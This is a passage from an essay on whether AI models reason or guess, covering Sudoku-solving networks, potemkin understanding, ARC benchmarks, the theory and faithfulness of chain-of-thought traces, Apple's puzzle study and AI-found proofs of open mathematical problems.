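Sudoku is a good case for this question because people solve it largely by the kind of argument Chrysippus's dog seemed to use, such as "this cell must be 3 or 7, the row already has a 3, so it is 7." A network that solves 87% of very hard Sudokus must respond to such constraints somehow. But a process that improves step by step and then stops need not be reasoning. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl does the same, and we wouldn't say its earlier positions support its final one.

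*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model guesses. The model has several fixed points, which are internal states that further revision leaves unchanged. Some of them correspond to wrong answers, and the model usually stays at the first one it reaches. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a wrong grid always breaks a rule or changes a given digit. Either error is easy to find by checking the grid against the rules and the given digits, so when the model stops at a wrong grid, it evidently isn't checking its answer this way.

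But that doesn't show that the earlier steps were guesses. People also settle on the first answer that looks right, sometimes after careful reasoning. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what the steps are, and they have no written trace to start from. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that probes alone won't show how the network works.

As a causal test, researchers could insert a wrong digit when the network is halfway through a Sudoku and check whether it then changes the digits that depend on that one and leaves the others alone. If it did, its revisions would follow the relations of support between digits, as the broad definition of inference requires. This result would not be enough to meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions or Boghossian's.

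### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Some language models do the opposite, stating a rule correctly and then failing to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it said they didn't rhyme.

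Their argument starts from exams, where a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands haikus. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model could give a correct definition without understanding haikus.

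Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they got about 28% of the yes-or-no answers wrong, which the researchers reported as a 55% failure rate on a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

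The models also contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge examples it had written, about 32% of its judgements conflicted with what it had set out to write. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, the figure was 1.5%, so by 2025 at least one model was rarely inconsistent in this way.

People can fail like this too. Ryle's stupid chess player knows every maxim by heart but can't apply them, and many students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what has already been put into it) but don't spot it in a story. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly, so it's unclear how unusual a 40% failure rate is. The bias tasks also depended partly on judgement,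 since the models had to find biases in posts from an internet forum.

The rhyme example is more convincing, because GPT-4o could identify the failure as soon as someone asked. Even so, Ryle would probably say that the mistake was to expect so much of a definition.

### The models of late 2026

The strongest models no longer fail the grid tests. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and at 92.5% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people without special training.

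The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with short interactive games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. In July 2026 the best score was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 about 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 98%.

Such high scores make it less likely that a model often uses shortcuts. In the 2025 study, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a shortcut, meaning a rule that fitted the examples but wasn't the intended one. A model that gets 98.5% of the grids right can't be using many rules that fail on the test grid. It could still be using unintended rules that happen to work there, and only checking the rules themselves would reveal that.

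Nobody seems to have published such a test of the late-2026 models. The closest is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which tested slightly older models by combining ARC with the idea of potemkin understanding. Given the usual examples, a model had to write the rule as a computer program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five new tasks on only 47%, 58% and 38% of them respectively.

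Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues also report that when a model's program was correct and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases. They see this as a sign of potemkin understanding, but a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so the low figure is not surprising. It does show that models sometimes wrote the right rule and then broke it. But each task came in a separate conversation, so a model had to find the rule again every time and may sometimes have found a different one.

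On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, the models passed all five tasks at most 8% of the time. Nobody gave the five tasks to a group of people, so there is no human score for comparison. The models mostly ran with little time to reason, and the newest models might do much better.

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether models apply a rule consistently by giving them ten test grids for each puzzle instead of one or a few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. This model is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but the result shows that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model can apply the rule consistently.

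They also found that the model's activations were more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked different. This suggests that the model represents something more general than the colours and shapes in each puzzle. But they haven't yet tested whether changing those activations makes the model recolour an object it would otherwise have moved.

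Some researchers doubt that the rule matters as long as the answers are right. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said it is more productive to talk about what models can do, and Mitchell replied that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust a model. In the puzzle about middles, the wrong reason gives the right answer for green, yellow and brown, but fails when orange replaces green.

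## Written reasoning and the mathematical proofs of 2026

When models solved grid puzzles and also stated a rule, nobody could tell whether they had used that rule. A reasoning trace at least comes before the answer, so it can affect it. It is harder to find out whether any effect depends on what the words mean.

A model writes a trace the same way it writes any other text. It runs the question through its layers, picks a token, adds that token to its input and runs again. After a few lines or many pages, it marks the end of the trace and writes its answer. Developers train models to do this on problems whose answers a program can check. If the final answer is right, they adjust the weights to make the whole text, including the trace, more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), who study planning at Arizona State University, point out in *Position* that this training usually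 ignores whether the steps in the trace are valid.

### Five cups and a ball

Suppose someone hides a ball under the third of five cups, then swaps cups 3 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 2. A person can follow the ball from 3 to 5 to 1 to 2. The problem is serial because the effect of each swap depends on where the ball was before that swap.

A transformer that has to answer immediately processes the whole list of swaps in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. A long enough list will therefore need more rounds than any fixed number of layers can perform. If the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, every forward pass needs only the last position and the next swap.

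Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this idea precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They proved how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known example |
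| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can compute anything a computer can if the number of steps is unlimited. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) illustrates what written steps add with rearrangements of five objects, like the cups.

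The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without written steps depends on a conjecture that most experts believe but these papers don't prove. The positive results concern idealised transformers and show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Still, they give a good reason to expect that some traces help the model compute its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention mechanisms called iteration heads that fetch the latest written result so that the model can compute the next one.

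The theory doesn't require the trace to be an argument or in English. For the cups, "5, 1, 2" would be enough, and so would any other way of writing those positions that the model can read. Pan and colleagues also report that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can sometimes work as well as a meaningful trace, although identical dots can't record where a ball is.

### Notes from the wrong maze

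Traces in ordinary English are hard to check for validity. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), also in Kambhampati's group, avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solves such a maze by exploring the most promising cells first, and it can print a line for every cell it considers or finishes with. A program can check each line of a trace written in this format.

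The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned to give only the path, some learned to write the correct search record first, and some learned to write a search record from a different maze first. The researchers later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes in the same three ways. The table shows how often each produced a legal path to the goal.

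| What came before the path in training | Small network, familiar kind of maze | Small network, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar kind of maze | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| The correct search record | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's search record | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

In the small networks, records from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones. When the researchers trained networks on cave-like mazes instead, those given wrong records got 89% of paths correct, compared with 56% for those given correct records. Mixing the two kinds gave worse results than using either throughout, so the researchers suggest that a consistent format matters more than meaning. Another explanation is that a record from the wrong maze still shows which cells are neighbours and what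 a search looks like, and a network that starts with random weights has to learn both.

For Qwen3-8B, wrong traces were slightly worse than no traces, and correct traces beat wrong ones on all five kinds of maze tested. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their others, but the table suggests they are not. The most striking finding, that irrelevant traces work as well as relevant ones, therefore carries over poorly from small networks to a pretrained language model, at least for mazes. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study in which language models answered questions better after fine-tuning on incorrect traces than on correct ones.

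A more secure finding is that even networks trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. This happened in 2% of correct answers from the network trained on ordinary mazes and 19% from the one trained on cave-like mazes. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the second network's accuracy from 56% to 89%, but by then more than half of its correct paths came after an invalid record. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were correct.

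A long trace can also make an easy problem look very hard. The group took a network trained on mazes and tested it on 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal. The network solved only five, and it often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Which steps change the answer?

The maze experiments are mainly about what models learn from traces. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined traces that eleven existing models wrote while solving mathematics problems. The models had between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters.

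To test a step, they changed its numbers slightly, cut off the trace after it and added the words "The final result is". They then measured how much the change affected the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well, because a step may matter only when the others can't make up for it. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

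score = ½ × (effect with earlier steps intact + effect with earlier steps changed).

For example, if changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in one case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the other, the step's score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B.

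Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps hardly affected accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. The study therefore shows that many steps are unnecessary but some are needed.

A step that has no effect on the answer may still be genuine. Someone who checks a correct sum and finds no mistake doesn't change her answer either. But in one example, the researchers introduced errors before a correct check, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. They also found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. When they added this direction while the model processed a check it had been ignoring, the model recovered the right answer in up to about half of such cases. So whether a model uses a written step depends on an internal state that the text doesn't show.

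The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while the models wrote out their reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often read the answer long before the text gave any sign of it. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Stopping the models as soon as a probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions but only 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

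Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning trace ends, and that later steps do not change that answer's probability.

These results don't mean that models usually have the answer before they start writing. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first written step, and that accuracy then rose gradually. The paper also found that a model given a finished trace tends to copy the answer stated in it, so changing an earlier step may have little effect even if the model needed that step to find the answer. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by cutting the trace off, but the steps before a late step may already contain the answer.

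DeepSeek's developers described the appearance of "aha" in their model's traces as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token, so the word doesn't reflect a sudden change inside the model. But something in the activations led the model to write it. Boppana and colleagues found that such moments, like backtracking, occur almost only in responses where their probes detect a large shift in the answer. The word may be imitation and still be a fairly good sign that the model's answer is changing.

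It is unclear how far this applies to the leading models of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues included large models from 2026, but only ones with published weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on their best models. Users often see a summary instead, and Kambhampati's group found that both traces and summaries made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

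### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes, as he told Quanta Magazine, that the models find answers by "approximate retrieval" from the text they were trained on, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the trace helps the way mumbling can help someone remember a name. Related words may work better than unrelated ones, but they needn't form an argument.

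His group describes a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some added text A for which

P(correct answer, given T and A) > P(correct answer, given T alone).

This formula does not require people to be able to read A. The group points out that an early version of DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that training it to write readable English made its answers less accurate. The hypothesis also fits how much models have improved at mathematics and programming, where a program can check their attempts and training can reinforce whatever worked.

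But the formula is equally true of a sound derivation. A correct list of the ball's positions makes the right answer more likely because it contains the information the model needs next. Reasoning would differ from retrieval in how the text helps. If someone changes "ball at 5" to "ball at 4" halfway through the list, a model that reasons from the list should continue from 4. There is no reason to expect that particular change in the answer if the model uses the text only as a cue for retrieval.

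Retrieval and reasoning can also happen together. For example, someone might remember that 7 × 6 is 42 and use it to work out 17 × 6. A model could retrieve each small step from its training and combine the steps into a calculation that nobody had written down.

If the words don't matter, a model might do without them and pass lists of numbers from step to step. Liang and Pan (2026) tested this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* with a small transformer that had to repeatedly multiply by a new number and add 1 on a loop of 50 numbers. With two or three rounds, they could find the intermediate results in its activations, and transplanting activations confirmed that the answer depended on those results. With four or more rounds, they could usually find only the last one or two. On loops whose length was a prime number, where fewer multiplications erase information about earlier results,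 accuracy fell and the intermediate results largely disappeared. Hidden steps therefore did not fully replace written ones in this network.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known attack on written reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple. They tested models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero, even when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle.

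Critics replied that a list of 1,023 moves tests whether a model can write a very long answer without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of getting them all right. Critics also noted that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

These are strong objections to the conclusion that the models weren't reasoning. They are weaker as a defense of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, because people expect a computer to follow a known procedure. Tal Linzen, whose lab published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not one calls this reasoning.

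Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed them on a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the problem. If he is right, the collapse was specific to certain models of 2025 and is little evidence of what a network can do by writing out its steps. Kambhampati explains the same progress differently: training has extended the number of steps a model can follow, its "inference horizon", without teaching it the general procedure. Researchers could help decide between these accounts by testing models on much longer puzzles, both familiar and newly invented, and comparing how accuracy falls with length in each kind.

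### Two open problems

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they are arranged as two equilateral triangles that share a side. Mathematicians wanted to know how fast the maximum number of pairs grows as n increases.

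Quanta Magazine reports that the model succeeded in one attempt. When asked whether proof-checking software had helped, Bubeck said that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use such software when they reason. He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but the released text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary is therefore evidence of the proof's ideas, but not of the steps the model took to find them.

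On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* When an object rotates in ordinary space, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace, other than {0} and the whole space, into itself.

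The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker accepts a line only if its built-in rules allow the step from earlier lines. The checker escapes Carroll's regress because it applies modus ponens as a rule instead of adding it as another premise.

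Both proofs are propositional arguments, so their validity depends on how their statements are related, not on where they came from. The checkers' approval therefore doesn't show that the model inferred anything, any more than Jones's brilliant moves against two grandmasters show that he can play chess.

Jones could copy grandmasters, but the model couldn't have found a complete solution in its training text or a look-up table, because mathematicians had looked for these answers for decades without finding them. A proof is also much harder to get right by luck than a single answer. Suppose it takes 100 steps, and at each one only one in ten plausible continuations leads to the goal. A system that chose among them at random would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Using software to reject the failures wouldn't help much, since there would be too many. The model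 must have been very good at choosing steps that fitted both the problem and one another.

Kambhampati acknowledges the achievement, saying of the unit distance proof, "We are in wondrous times." His hypothesis allows for new results, because a model can combine fragments of many arguments, and training with checkers has favoured valid ways of combining them. Human proofs also consist largely of known techniques in new combinations, so a proof's novelty doesn't show that any part of it came from something other than retrieval.

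This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it much weaker. Retrieval in the ordinary sense means finding a stored answer or a very similar one, and that can't explain the proofs. If "retrieval" also includes choosing fragments because they support one another and adapting them until every step is valid, it covers most of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. Approximate retrieval remains a rival explanation only if it predicts something that reasoning doesn't, such as failure whenever a proof needs a step unlike any in the training text.

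Researchers with access to the raw traces could look for more direct evidence by replacing a lemma (a minor result on the way to the main one) with an equally plausible false statement and letting the model continue. A model that follows the argument should detect the error, or at least no longer be able to reach the theorem by valid steps. As a control, they could reword the lemma without changing its meaning, which should make no difference.

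Even a good result would not satisfy every account of inference. The trace is made of sentences, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account requires, but they also require the rules of inference to be built into the system, not just to describe its best work. On Boghossian's account, the model must take its lemmas to support the theorem. It writes "therefore" in the right places, but a model can also write that it carried the one when it did something else, so such words prove little about the process.

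### Two proofs that 65 is no accident

Knowing that a proof is valid is not the same as understanding it. The mathematician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026) illustrates the difference in *Mathematical Understanding* with an old observation about square numbers. 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

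(a² + b²) × (c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

The formula can be checked by multiplying out both sides, but it seems arbitrary. Another proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The "norm" of such a number is a² + b², so the norms are exactly the sums of two squares. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

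Both proofs establish the same theorem, but the second explains where the formula comes from, and its ideas are useful throughout number theory. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people who want to understand a proof are not satisfied with checking each step, and also want to know why the steps come in that order. More recently, Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris have argued that understanding a proof means seeing it as a rational plan that one could have worked out.

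In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston thought that few of them seriously doubted the theorem, and that they wanted a proof people could understand. Some later computer proofs take up terabytes. But mathematicians can study a five-page counterexample and may learn from it, as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, whether or not the model that found it understands anything.

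For Avigad, understanding mathematics means having the abilities that make mathematical reasoning possible. Someone who understands a proof can justify its steps, find similar proofs and recognise when a new problem is an old one in a different form. On his account, these abilities count as understanding whether a student, a conventional program or a neural network has them. The account covers more than outward behaviour, though, because some abilities are part of others. For example, adding long numbers depends on adding single digits.

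A valid proof is evidence of only some of these abilities. As late as January 2026, Avigad wrote that language models were good at suggesting promising strategies but worse at getting the details right. A sense of strategy is much of what Poincaré meant by understanding, so the models may have had part of mathematical understanding before they could reliably produce proofs. Proof-checking software, by contrast, gets every detail right but cannot identify which theorems are worth proving.

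Mathematicians could test for explanation and transfer by asking what would change if the problem were different. Every linear operator on a complex space of finite dimension greater than one has an invariant subspace of the required kind. Someone who understands the new counterexample should therefore be able to say exactly where it depends on the space having infinitely many dimensions, and which further conditions on the operator would make the construction fail. They might also be able to adapt the idea to a related problem. A model that could do all this in cases the published literature doesn't cover would meet both Woodward's and Avigad's standards, and it would be hard to name an ability it still lacked.

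A model's sense of which ideas matter is harder to test, because an idea's importance may take a long time to become clear. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended a formula called the zeta function to complex numbers and worked out some of its properties. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used his idea in 1896 to prove a central theorem about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians could ask a model today which idea in its proof deserves a name and further study, but they may need as long to find out whether it chose well.
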